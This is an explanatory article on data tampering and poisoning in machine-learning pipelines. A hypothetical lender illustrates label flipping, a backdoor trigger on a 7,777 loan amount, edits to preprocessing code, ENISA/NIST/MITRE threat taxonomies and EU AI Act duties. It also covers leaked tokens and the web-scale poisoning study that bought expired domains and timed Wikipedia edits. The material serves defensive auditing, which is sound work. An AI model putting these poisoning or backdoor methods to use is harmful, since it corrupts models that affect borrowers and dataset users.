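# Data tampering in machine learning: storage, preprocessing and feature selection

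## What data tampering is and where it can happen

Data tampering in machine learning is an unauthorised or unjustified change to data after its collection, or to the code and settings that transform the data. A training algorithm derives a model's rules, such as when to approve a loan or flag an email, from past examples. A person who can alter those examples can therefore alter the rules without touching the model. Tampering can make a model less accurate overall, make it fail on cases an attacker chose, or make it treat groups of people unequally.

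### How a model learns from a table

A hypothetical lender has a table of 10,000 past loans, with one loan per row. Each feature is a measured or computed property of the loan, usually a column, such as the borrower's income or the amount borrowed. Another column holds the label, which is the recorded answer that the model should learn to predict, in this case whether the borrower repaid. People in group A received 8,000 loans and repaid 5,600 of them (70%), while people in group B received 2,000 and repaid 1,200 (60%). In total, 6,800 loans were repaid, so a model that approved everybody would be right about 68% of the rows, and a useful model has to do better.

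Supervised learning means learning from labelled rows. The model has adjustable numbers called parameters. The simplest models have one weight per feature and compute a score by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The training algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and computes predictions for a batch of rows. It measures the gap between predictions and labels with a formula called the loss function, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. It repeats these steps many times, searching for the parameters w that minimise L(D, w), where D is the set of training rows and L is the loss. Every row in D contributes to L, so a false row affects the weights in the same way as a true one.

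A model can score well on its training rows by fitting quirks that don't carry over to new cases, so engineers hold some rows back. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters and the validation set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not fix, such as the number of rows in each batch. The test set is used in neither step, so it gives an estimate of how the model will do on new cases. ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a threat report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives 80% for training and 20% for testing as an example of a split. If the test score is good enough, the lender starts using the model. A new application has features but no label, so the model predicts whether the applicant would repay, and the lender acts on the prediction. Once a loan is repaid or defaults, the lender adds it to the table as a new row.

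### The data path

The data path is the sequence of stores and operations that data passes through from collection to a model's prediction. The lender's data path is fairly ordinary.

Loan records come from branches and an outside credit-data supplier, and are kept in rented cloud storage. Every night a script cleans them by correcting inconsistent entries and filling gaps, for instance by putting in a typical income where one is missing. Encoding then turns words into numbers, because the model can only do arithmetic. One common method, one-hot encoding, replaces a column such as employment status with one new column per possible value, and writes 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Scaling brings features to comparable ranges, so that incomes in the tens of thousands do not outweigh a count of years. Some teams also augment their data by adding altered copies whose labels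 should stay the same, such as a rotated photograph of a dog. Augmentation is common with images and text, but there are fewer ways to do it with a table of loans. Cleaning, encoding, scaling and augmentation, along with any filtering of rows, all count as preprocessing.

Feature engineering computes new columns from existing ones, such as the monthly repayment as a share of income. Feature selection chooses which columns the model may use, either by hand or with an algorithm run on the data. The lender selects features once a month and retrains the model immediately afterwards.

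A loan application goes through the same encoding, scaling and feature code as the training rows did, so if someone alters a scaling setting, the lender's decisions may change the same day. An alteration to the stored table reaches the cleaned copy overnight, but no model is trained on it until the next monthly run. If someone alters the table the day after retraining, the lender has nearly a month to find the change before it affects a model.

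### Tampering and its neighbours

Definitions from general computer security fit most data tampering in machine learning. *Tampering*, a unit in Microsoft's training material on threat modelling, covers modifying, deleting and inserting data without authorisation, whether the data is in a cache, on a network or in a database. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the matching property, *data integrity*, as data not having been altered without authorisation in storage, during processing or in transit.

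Tampering can be hard to distinguish from honest error. NIST's glossary entry for *tampering* requires an intentional act, while ENISA also counts unintentional manipulation. Many people who could damage a dataset are authorised to write to it, so the definition used here includes unjustified changes. An analyst with write access who marks a friend's default as repaid has permission but no legitimate reason. An engineer who converts a currency at the wrong rate has a legitimate reason but makes an honest error. Both can leave identical rows, so an auditor who finds a false value has to check who changed it, when, and on what grounds to learn which of the two happened.

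Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. It only partly overlaps with tampering. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that floods people with spam containing a competitor's name, until their spam filters learn to discard the competitor's real emails. This is poisoning but not tampering, because the data was bad before the filter's owner collected it, and nobody broke into anything or changed a stored record. A developer who alters the test set to hide a weak model is tampering, but this isn't poisoning because it doesn't change what the model learns.

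Adversarial examples are inputs altered to fool a trained model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places them at the deployment stage. The altered input resembles the original, often so closely that a person would not notice the difference, but the model's prediction changes. For example, an applicant who adjusts the stated loan amount until the lender's model approves the application has made a crude adversarial example. The training data and the model's parameters are unchanged, so the model scores the next applicant as usual. Someone who alters an application after the lender receives it but before the model scores it has tampered with data on the data path. If that alteration fools the model, the altered application is also an adversarial example.

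### Injecting rows, editing rows and changing the code

Injection adds new rows, while editing changes or deletes rows that the lender already holds. The same person may be able to do both, but they require different access. Editing requires write access to the store, whereas anyone who can get a false record into the lender's intake can inject, perhaps by taking out a loan under an invented identity.

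Suppose an attacker wants group B to look like a worse risk and can tamper with 100 rows. The figures below use the whole table, before the lender sets any rows aside for testing.

| What the attacker does | Rows in the table | Group B loans | Group B loans repaid | Group B repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60.0% |
| Injects 100 false defaults | 10,100 | 2,100 | 1,200 | 57.1% |
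| Deletes 100 repaid loans | 9,900 | 1,900 | 1,100 | 57.9% |
| Changes 100 labels from repaid to defaulted | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 55.0% |

Changing a label does the most damage per row because it both removes a true record and adds a false one. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) states more generally that deleting k rows and inserting k new ones is equivalent to modifying k rows. To reach 55% without changing labels, the attacker would need to either inject about 182 rows or delete about 222. Changing labels also leaves the row count at 10,000, so a nightly check on the size of the table would catch injection and deletion but not label changes.

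Most published attacks add new points to the training data rather than modify or delete existing ones. Poisoning was originally a broader idea. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, credits the term to Barreno and colleagues and says it covers inserting, modifying and deleting training points. Later formal definitions often include only insertion. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the attacker adds a set of points P to the training rows D, so the training algorithm minimises the loss on D and P together instead of on D alone, as its owner intended. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses the same set-up for models that predict a number.

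*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) explains this preference. It calls the power to change existing data "perhaps less realistic" because an attacker who hasn't breached the defender's database can only inject new data. That judgement is sensible for an outsider who plants material on the public web for a company to collect, but much weaker for the lender, whose table is in a store that employees and a cloud provider can reach. Someone securing that store has to assume that an attacker can breach it, a case the research sets aside.

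The lender also can't assume that results about injection apply to editing. An attacker who only injects rows leaves the true rows in place, where they still move the model's weights in the right direction during training. An attacker who edits the data can remove true rows or, with enough access, alter every row in the table, which injection can't do. Lu and colleagues note that this difference can greatly affect how an attack works and how well it performs. Some work does cover editing, including *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), which considers attackers who make bounded changes to the features or labels of existing rows and attackers who replace up to n rows with anything they like.

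Published attacks usually come with a poisoning budget, the number or share of training rows that the attacker can add or change. Papers calculate the share differently. Lu and colleagues divide the number of injected rows by the size of the original training set, whereas *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks* divides it by the size of the enlarged one. The difference is negligible for 100 rows injected into the lender's table (1% versus 0.99%) but large for 10,000 (100% versus 50%).

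A tamperer may also leave the rows unchanged and edit the code or settings that transform them. If the nightly script fills missing incomes with a typical value, someone could make it fill them with zero. Comparing the stored originals with last month's backup would reveal nothing wrong, because they haven't changed, but every loan with a missing income now looks like a loan to someone with no income. A row budget describes this badly, since one edited line of code can affect thousands of rows. Vassilev and colleagues treat control of source code as a separate capability from control of training data, though they mainly mean the code of the learning algorithm, including its third-party libraries, rather than a lender's cleaning script.

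### Who could do it

ENISA groups potential attackers of AI systems largely by type and motive: criminals after money, states, competitors, ideologues, and insiders with a grudge. Grouping them by what they can access is more useful to someone securing a data path.

Insiders can tamper with data using permissions they already have. At the lender, an analyst may be able to edit labels in the table, and the engineer who maintains the cleaning script can change how every row is processed without opening the table. A supplier, such as the credit-data company, could alter or omit records before sending them, deliberately or by accident, and the lender may have nothing to compare them with. A storage provider, or a rogue employee there, might be able to reach the files directly, bypassing the lender's access rules. A thief with stolen credentials has the same permissions as the account's owner,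 and the log will record the thief's actions under the owner's name.

Firms that hire someone else to train their models add another party who could tamper. Cinà and colleagues point out that a dishonest trainer can interfere with the whole training procedure, but the model must still score well because the customer will test it on data that the trainer has never had. The lender trains its own models, so it avoids this exposure.

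### Availability attacks and integrity attacks

Researchers classify attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack aims to raise a model's errors in general, until the model is no longer worth using. The straightforward method is to flip labels. If someone flipped enough of the lender's labels at random, the model's approvals would become closer to random guesses. This method tends to be demanding because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, it may require changing a large percentage of the training rows.

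An integrity attack aims to cause chosen errors while the model otherwise works normally. The name can be confusing, because all data tampering violates integrity in the ordinary security sense. In a targeted attack, the errors affect particular cases. An attacker might edit the records of past borrowers who closely resemble one future applicant, so that the model approves that applicant and treats nearly everyone else as before. A backdoor attack ties the error to a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker can reproduce. The attacker could find the loans for an unusual sum such as 7,777, mark them all as repaid, and later apply for exactly 7,777. A backdoor attack requires access to both the training data and the input that the model will score, but anyone who can fill in a loan application already has the second.

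Harm to one group of people does not fit neatly under either heading. Cinà and colleagues mention work on poisoning that makes a model less fair while preserving its accuracy, so measuring overall accuracy would not reveal the harm.

Availability attacks are usually easier to notice. Vassilev and colleagues say that monitoring standard measures such as accuracy will normally expose them, because the drop is large. For the lender, this depends on when the tampering happened. If the attacker altered the stored table before the lender split it, the test set also contains altered rows, so the test score partly measures how well the model reproduces the attacker's changes. If, in the extreme case, someone swaps "repaid" and "defaulted" throughout the table, the model learns to approve the wrong people but still gets a good score, because the test labels are swapped too. The table's overall repayment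 rate would fall from 68% to 32%, which might alert the lender.

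## Listing the threats with ENISA's taxonomy

An auditor who checks the lender's data path needs a list of threats. ENISA's 2020 report lists 74, including data tampering. ENISA wrote the list for AI systems in every sector, so it doesn't rank the threats or estimate how likely each one is. To use it, the lender has to drop the entries unrelated to altered data, merge the ones that overlap, and add who can write to each part of the data path.

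### A method in five steps

ENISA's threat modelling method starts with what the system needs and ends with whether a given threat could succeed:

1. Identify the objectives, meaning the security properties the system should have. The lender wants its loan records to stay accurate (integrity), its nightly run to finish (availability) and its borrowers' incomes to stay private (confidentiality).
2. Survey the system by mapping its components and its links to outside systems. The lender's map is its data path, including the credit-data supplier and the cloud store.
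3. Identify the assets that need protection. ENISA sorts them into data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts. The loan table is data, cleaning is a process, and the cloud store is part of the environment. Artefacts include access lists and the schema, which defines the table's columns and what each may contain.
4. Identify the threats that could stop an asset from meeting the objectives.
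5. Identify the vulnerabilities, usually by checking whether known attacks would work.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat do harm. For example, a weak password on an analyst's account is a vulnerability because it could let a threat, such as a thief, log in as the analyst.

ENISA mostly leaves the fifth step to its readers, because vulnerabilities depend on how an organisation uses its system. ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) helps by listing eleven vulnerabilities for poisoning, including poor management of access rights, use of uncontrolled data, and no detection of poisoned samples in the training set. Some, such as "Model easy to poison", are too vague to check, but the lender can check for poor access management by asking which accounts can edit the label column and whether each of them needs to.

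Integrity matters most for tampering, and ENISA links several other properties to it. If somebody can alter records unnoticed, the lender can't be sure that the records are genuine and can't hold the right person responsible for a change. ENISA also gives an example close to the lender's business, in which poor or biased input data leads an automated system to misclassify people and exclude them from a service.

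### Eight categories of threat

ENISA sorts its threats by the kind of event. The examples below are the lender's.

| Category | Meaning | Rows in ENISA's annex | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity and abuse | Malicious acts meant to steal, alter or destroy something | 39 | An analyst takes a bribe to change repayment labels |
| Eavesdropping, interception and hijacking | Listening to, interrupting or taking over a communication | 5 | An intruder intercepts the supplier's files |
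| Physical attacks | Destroying, altering, stealing or getting into physical assets | 5 | A burglar damages a branch server |
| Unintentional damage | Harm that nobody intended | 19 | An engineer converts a currency at the wrong rate |
| Failures or malfunctions | Hardware or software that works badly or not at all | 15 | A crash corrupts a file |
| Outages | Unexpected loss of a service or a drop in its quality | 2 | The link to the cloud store goes down |
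| Disasters | Serious accidents and natural catastrophes | 2 | A flood destroys a data centre |
| Legal | Legal action by third parties | 9 | The supplier sues to stop the lender using its data |

The annex has 96 rows because some threats appear in more than one category. Those rows have 72 different names, fewer than the 74 threats ENISA reports, so an auditor should number the rows rather than try to match that total.

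Nefarious activity is the largest category, but the lender should read it together with unintentional damage and failures, because fraud, a human error and a software fault can all produce the same false income figure. It can set aside most of the other categories, since an outage or a flood usually delays or destroys data rather than altering it. An interrupted transfer is an exception, because it can leave an incomplete table that looks complete.

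### The entry on data tampering

ENISA's three-sentence entry on data tampering says that AI designers and engineers could manipulate or expose data, deliberately or by accident. It lists storage and processes such as feature selection as routes for manipulation. The harms it lists are interference with the model's inference (its predictions) and severe discrimination caused by bias.

One change can do both kinds of harm. Suppose length of employment helps predict repayment in group B but adds little in group A, and an engineer drops that column. The model would make more mistakes about group B and might refuse more of its members. Overall accuracy would hardly change, because group B is only a fifth of the table.

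The entry doesn't mention suppliers, storage providers or thieves. Other entries cover most of them, along with particular parts of the data path.

### Related entries along the data path

A dishonest or careless supplier falls under the entry on data brokers and providers. ENISA describes suppliers who insert malicious data, delete records or remove features before the data arrives. Once the lender has the data, the relevant entry is the one on manipulation of data sets and the data transfer process. It covers changes to stored data and to the transfer, but ENISA limits it to remotely accessible infrastructure provided by a third party. This includes the lender's cloud storage, but not a spreadsheet on a branch manager's laptop.

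An access control list records which users may read or change a file. ENISA's entry on manipulating these lists concerns groups inside other groups, where members of the inner group inherit the outer group's permissions. If the data team can edit the loan table, and the lender adds the branch staff's group to the data team's group so that they can read a report, every branch employee can edit the table too. An auditor who checks only the permissions on each person's own account would miss this.

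ENISA also lists corruption of data indexes. An index stores the values of a column in order, so that software can find rows without reading the whole table. An attacker, a crash or a lost connection while the system is copying an index can corrupt it. If the lender's training script finds loans through a faulty index, it could miss rows that are still in the table, and a check of the table alone would not reveal the problem.

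The entry on preprocessing covers only schemas, although its title suggests a wider scope. ENISA uses "schema poisoning" for any manipulation of a schema intended to compromise the programs that rely on it. An attacker can also remove schema information that later steps need, causing those steps to fail. At the lender, somebody could change the schema to describe monthly incomes as yearly ones. The income figures would still be correct, but the cleaning script would misread them.

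For feature selection, ENISA describes an algorithm that picks features which predict only some classes well and neglects the ones needed for difficult classes. Classes are the categories a model predicts, which for the lender are repaid and defaulted. With poorly selected features, the lender's model might recognise reliable borrowers but miss most of the people who will default.

ENISA lists label tampering under several entries. The label manipulation entry covers wrong or imprecise labels, including random changes and deliberate switches. The entry on manipulation of labelled data also covers adding and deleting labelled rows. A separate entry describes an attacker who adds random rows until no model trained on the data can make meaningful predictions.

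Altered validation data can end training too early. Some training algorithms stop when the error on the validation set rises too much, since this often means the model has begun to fit quirks in its training rows. False validation rows could raise that error early and leave the lender with an undertrained model.

Augmenting a dataset can add rows that are inconsistent with the original data. ENISA is particularly concerned about adding very varied, automatically generated rows to a dataset that already represents its subject well. The lender would face this threat if it began generating artificial loans, perhaps to make up for the small number in group B.

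### The lender's working list

The table below follows the lender's data path, with ENISA's entries in brackets. The last two columns are specific to this lender and don't come from ENISA.

| Stage | Threat | Who can write there | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of records | Someone omits or alters loans before sending them (data brokers and providers) | Credit-data supplier, branch staff | Wrong repayment rates, perhaps for only one group |
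| Transfer to the cloud | Someone alters a file on the way (data transfer process) | Network and cloud operators, intruders | Anything from one false loan to a corrupt batch |
| Stored table | Someone adds, edits or deletes rows (data tampering, manipulation of data sets) | Analysts, database administrators, cloud staff, thieves with stolen credentials | Errors in chosen cases or in general |
| Label column | Someone swaps "repaid" and "defaulted" (label manipulation, manipulation of labelled data) | Analysts, staff who record repayments | Approval of bad loans or refusal of good applicants |
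| Access groups | A new group membership gives too many people edit rights (access control list manipulation) | Account administrators | None directly, but it allows other changes |
| Index | Searches miss some loans (corruption of data indexes) | Database administrators | Training on only part of the table |
| Schema | Someone changes what a column means (compromising preprocessing) | Data engineers | Wrong values in many rows |
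| Cleaning, encoding and scaling | Someone changes the code or a setting (data tampering) | Data engineers | Wrong values in thousands of rows, and wrong decisions the same day |
| Feature selection | Someone removes a useful column or adds a harmful one (data tampering, compromising feature selection) | Data scientists | More errors or refusals, perhaps in only one group |
| Validation rows | Someone adds misleading rows (compromising validation data) | Analysts, data scientists | A half-trained model or badly chosen settings |
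| Test rows | Someone alters rows to hide a weak model (data tampering) | Data scientists | Use of a model that the lender should have rejected |
| New application | Someone alters it before scoring (data tampering) | Branch staff, operators of the scoring system | A wrong decision on one loan |

An auditor with little time could begin with the label column and the preprocessing code. Many employees can change a label, and doing so leaves the row count the same. Few can change the code, but a single edit to it can affect nearly every loan.

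### Problems with the taxonomy

The overlaps make incidents hard to count. If an analyst changes 100 labels in the cloud store, the change fits data tampering, data poisoning, label manipulation, manipulation of labelled data, reduction of data accuracy and insider threat. Two auditors could record it under different names, so the lender should choose one main entry for each row of its own list. STRIDE, a threat modelling method that ENISA mentions, avoids much of this overlap because it has only six categories, one of which is tampering with data, but it gives an auditor less help in finding where tampering could happen.

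ENISA's fields for impact and affected assets are also unreliable. Its entry on data tampering lists processes, environment and tools, and models as the affected assets, but not data, so anyone who filters the annex for threats to data will miss it. The entry also covers exposure of data, yet omits confidentiality from the possible impacts. ENISA describes label manipulation identically under nefarious activity and failures, but gives the impact as availability and integrity in one place and confidentiality and integrity in the other. A wrong label doesn't normally disclose anything, so listing confidentiality is probably a mistake.

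Filtering by category can also hide relevant entries. ENISA lists data tampering only under nefarious activity, which it defines as intended and malicious, even though the tampering entry includes accidents. It lists compromised feature selection only as unintentional damage, so an auditor looking for deliberate attacks on feature selection will find little more than the brief mention in the tampering entry.

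Some parts of the data path have no specific threat entry in ENISA's taxonomy. ENISA lists preprocessing algorithms as assets, but it has no entry for someone changing the lender's cleaning script. The nearest entries concern schemas and compromised machine learning libraries. Test data is also listed as an asset but, unlike validation data, has no threat entry of its own. The lender can put both cases under data tampering, as the table above does, but it has to identify them itself.

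A more serious problem is ENISA's assumption, stated in a footnote, that the data sources for AI are protected and secure. ENISA applies this assumption inconsistently, since the annex includes dishonest suppliers and manipulated stores. The lender shouldn't make it at all. Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026) summarises ENISA's analysis of 8,257 incidents from 2025, of which 39.5% involved unauthorised access. Criminals also continued to target cloud environments and outside providers. These figures are a good reason not to treat a data store as secure by default, although they don't show how often intruders altered data rather than stealing it or locking it for ransom.

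### ENISA's later work

In its 2021 report, ENISA reduced the list to six threats and seven sub-threats. Tampering no longer has an entry, because ENISA's definition of poisoning now includes altering data or a model to change an algorithm's behaviour "in a chosen direction". The new list is easier to use and shows the stages at which each threat can occur.

ENISA's taxonomy is less suited to an audit of the data path, though. An honest mistake isn't aimed at a particular outcome, so it has to go under human error, which ENISA treats as a type of failure. ENISA marks poisoning as possible during collection, cleaning, preprocessing and training, but not during testing or evaluation, so an altered test set has no obvious place in the taxonomy. The taxonomy also leaves out threats against supporting infrastructure, which for the lender includes the cloud service holding its table.

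ENISA doesn't appear to have replaced the 2020 taxonomy. The ENISA Advisory Group (2025) still cited the 2020 report in a June 2025 opinion paper. A July 2026 note on frontier AI by ENISA (2026) focuses on how quickly attackers can now find and exploit software flaws, but it also warns that they can get inside an organisation through a trusted software update or a compromised open-source component, which could let them reach the lender's preprocessing code. In September, ENISA (2026) published the *Threat Landscape 2026*, its regular review of cyber threats across the EU.

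### The NIST and MITRE taxonomies

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so it is useful for working out what each person with access could do to a model. Its four categories of poisoning (availability, targeted, backdoor and model) also describe the effect on predictions more precisely than ENISA's entries do. But it covers only deliberate attacks, not an engineer's mistake or a corrupt index after a crash.

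MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, run by the US non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's aim at a given point in an attack, such as getting into a system or keeping access to it. Poisoning training data is one of the techniques, and it includes changing labels as well as the underlying data. ATLAS grew out of MITRE's Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which was one of the sources for the terms ENISA used in 2020.

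ENISA's tampering entry covers the earlier case of the nightly script that fills missing incomes with zero, whether or not somebody did this on purpose. If it was an attack, NIST's categories help describe what the attacker controlled and how the model changed, and ATLAS helps reconstruct how the attacker got in. Neither helps much if it was an engineer's mistake. ENISA's list is therefore a better starting point for auditing the data path, even though the other two describe attacks more clearly.

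### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act generally treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and their providers must meet legal requirements. A lender that builds its own model and puts it into service under its own name is a provider.

Article 10 requires suitable data governance for training, validation and test data. The provider must consider the data's origin and preparation, including labelling, cleaning, updating and aggregation. It must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for its purpose.

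Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures against data poisoning, from prevention to recovery.

The term "unauthorised third party" clearly covers a thief with stolen credentials, but less clearly covers the lender's own analyst, who has permission to edit the table. Article 10 has no such limit, since a false label is an error no matter who entered it. The lender should therefore treat insider edits and honest mistakes as data governance problems as well as security problems.

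These requirements don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other high-risk uses named in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

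*prEN 18282*, a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, sets out how providers could meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. A provider would identify its assets, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then choose measures. This is close to ENISA's method, except that vulnerabilities come before threats. The draft's definition of data poisoning includes data that a model uses to make predictions, so it could cover an application that somebody alters before scoring. Conventional security for the supporting infrastructure is outside the draft's scope, so the lender would need other standards for much of its cloud storage.

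The draft entered its enquiry stage, when national bodies and others can comment, on 7 May 2026. The German standards body DIN (2026) set 15 July as the deadline for public comments in Germany, and the planned publication date is 12 January 2027. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have temporarily allowed a standard to skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry, to speed up work on AI standards. Any comments are then left for the next version. If this applies to prEN 18282, the published text may differ little from the draft. Even after publication, following the standard will create a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.

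## Examining stored data and data in transfer

To find out who could have altered the lender's loan table, an auditor has to check more than the table's permissions page. People can also get write access through groups, links that work without an account, and the scripts and folders used to move files. The auditor lists every account and credential that can write to each store on the data path.

### Counting the accounts that can write

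Suppose the lender's cloud store has a role whose members can add, overwrite and delete loan records. The role's page lists five entries: two analysts, a database administrator, the account that runs the nightly cleaning script, and a group called Branch Reporting. The group contains 60 other accounts, which inherit the role's permissions, so 64 accounts can change the loan records.

To get this number, the auditor replaces each group with its members, repeats this until only accounts remain, and removes duplicates. If one of the analysts also joined Branch Reporting, she would appear twice. The lender could not then revoke her write access by deleting only her own entry from the role, because she could still write through the group.

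Some people outside the 64 can also write to the table. Anyone who manages the membership of Branch Reporting could join the group, change a label and leave, so the auditor needs the group's membership history as well as its current member list. Anyone who can edit the cleaning script can write to the table through the script's account.

The auditor should also record what each account can do. Someone who can add files but not delete them can only inject data, while someone who can do both can replace the whole table.

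### Links and leaked tokens

An access token is a string of characters that grants permissions to whoever holds it. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, lets customers include one in a web link to stored files. The customer can limit which files the link opens, whether its holder can read, write, list or delete them, which network addresses it works from and when it expires (Microsoft, 2023).

Microsoft's AI researchers got these settings wrong when they published a link to open-source training data that opened their entire storage account. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the account also held backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords and private keys. According to The Stack, the link gave full control, including write access, and was set to expire in 2051. Anyone who followed it could therefore have overwritten the training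 data. ITPro's *Microsoft mishap leaves 38TB of private data exposed for three years* dates the mistake to 2020 and its discovery to June 2023.

A list of role members wouldn't have revealed this problem, because anyone with the link can use it without an account. The lender's auditor has to search code, notebooks, emails and shared folders for tokens, then find out what each one allows. For Azure, Trend Micro notes that ordinary storage tools can show whether a token permits reading, writing, deleting or listing.

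Many tokens end up in public datasets. In 2026 the security company Truffle Security scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models. Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that the scan found 221,303 different credentials that still worked. They included 787 Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and could have let a stranger alter the owner's datasets. Most of the Hugging Face tokens the team could trace had first leaked elsewhere, and other people had then scraped them into a dataset. Owners had published 63 of the Hugging Face tokens in their own repositories.

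One working cloud key belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Somebody had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, the conversation ended up in a public collection of chat logs, and about 18 copies were made. Deleting one copy would have left the key exposed in the others, so the company had to revoke the key.

### Labels, backups and feature stores

The lender's labels come from a separate repayment system, and every month the training script matches them to loans by loan number. An employee who can write to the repayment system can therefore change a label without opening the loan table, or change a loan number so that the label attaches to somebody else's loan. If the lender paid an outside firm to check labels, that firm's upload token would also belong on the list. Ayrey's team found a data-labelling vendor's upload token in one of the vendor's own public datasets.

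A backup needs separate write permissions from the table it copies. If the same administrator can write to both, he can make the same false change in each, and comparing them will not reveal it. Old backups also get deleted, so a lender that keeps 30 nightly backups has no clean copy left once a false row has gone unnoticed for 30 nights.

A feature store is a database that stores computed features, such as monthly repayment as a share of income, and supplies them to models. It often has a historical copy for training and a faster copy for live predictions. A change to the live copy can alter loan decisions the same day, while a change to the historical copy takes effect only at the next retraining. Different accounts may have write access to each copy, and the job that moves data between them can usually write to at least one.

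### Following a file in transfer

The credit-data supplier exports its file, a transfer service sends it, a landing folder receives it, and an import script loads it into the loan table. The auditor lists who can write to the file at each step.

*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and agencies in four countries, recommends encrypting data in transit with a protocol such as TLS. TLS makes it very hard for an outsider on the network to alter a file unnoticed, but it protects only the connection between two machines. If a file arrives at 6 p.m. and the import script runs at 2 a.m., anyone with write access to the landing folder has eight hours to edit it. The guidance therefore advises organisations to protect data against insiders and intruders from the moment it arrives.

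### Datasets made of web links

Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the images themselves. This saves the publisher storage and avoids redistributing copyrighted or private pictures. But a website's owner can replace an image after it has been listed, so two people who use the same list a month apart may train on different data. The lender would have the same weakness if its cleaning script fetched exchange rates from an outside web page every month.

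Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated the cost of tampering with datasets published as lists of image addresses and captions. If a website owner stops paying for a domain name, somebody else can buy it and serve new images from the old addresses. The buyer can't change the captions, which remain in the publisher's list.

The researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, then checked whether it was for sale. They later added three datasets from 2023. The table shows some of their results, with the number of images calculated from the percentages.

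| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Approximate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 600 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
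| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | at least 0.01% | 35,000 |

Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released. It had taken nearly a year to compile, and by then an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

The study's best-known figure is $60, the cost at July 2023 prices of controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for a year. In a test on their own copy of the dataset, the researchers needed only 1,000 altered images to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. However, $60 might not have been enough for this attack, because the altered images had to have suitable captions, and the researchers allowed themselves $1,000 to buy the right domains.

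This attack only affects people who download the images after the domain changes hands. The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains, including at least one from each. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their servers returned only error messages.

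The study also covered Wikipedia, whose volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. Model developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps any false edit that was live when the software copied the page. The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given one:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot)

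If the software reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, it would probably reach it at about the same point in the next one. The predicted times were usually within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimates of the true times. Carlini and colleagues used these predictions and the speed of past corrections to estimate that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit. These edits would be poisoning rather than tampering, since they come before collection, but an auditor who checks the corrected live page won't find them.

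These prices and percentages are now out of date, although CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* notes that the 2025 NSA guidance still cited the $60 figure. Six of the datasets have since added hashes, short values that let a user check whether an image has changed. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that LAION's datasets were no longer public by June 2024 because they contained child sexual abuse material. It also presents CommonCatalog, a dataset of openly licensed images that its publishers can store and distribute themselves instead of relying on other people's websites.

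Link-based datasets are still in use. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading Incidents1M, where some links were dead and others could return error pages disguised as images. The paper's software checks that each download is complete, but a complete file can still contain a different picture from the one the publisher labelled.

Dead links can also change a dataset slightly, even if nobody replaces an image. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared images that no longer downloaded with those that still did, and found that the missing images had more faces and higher quality scores on average, though the differences were small.

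### Corrupted search indexes

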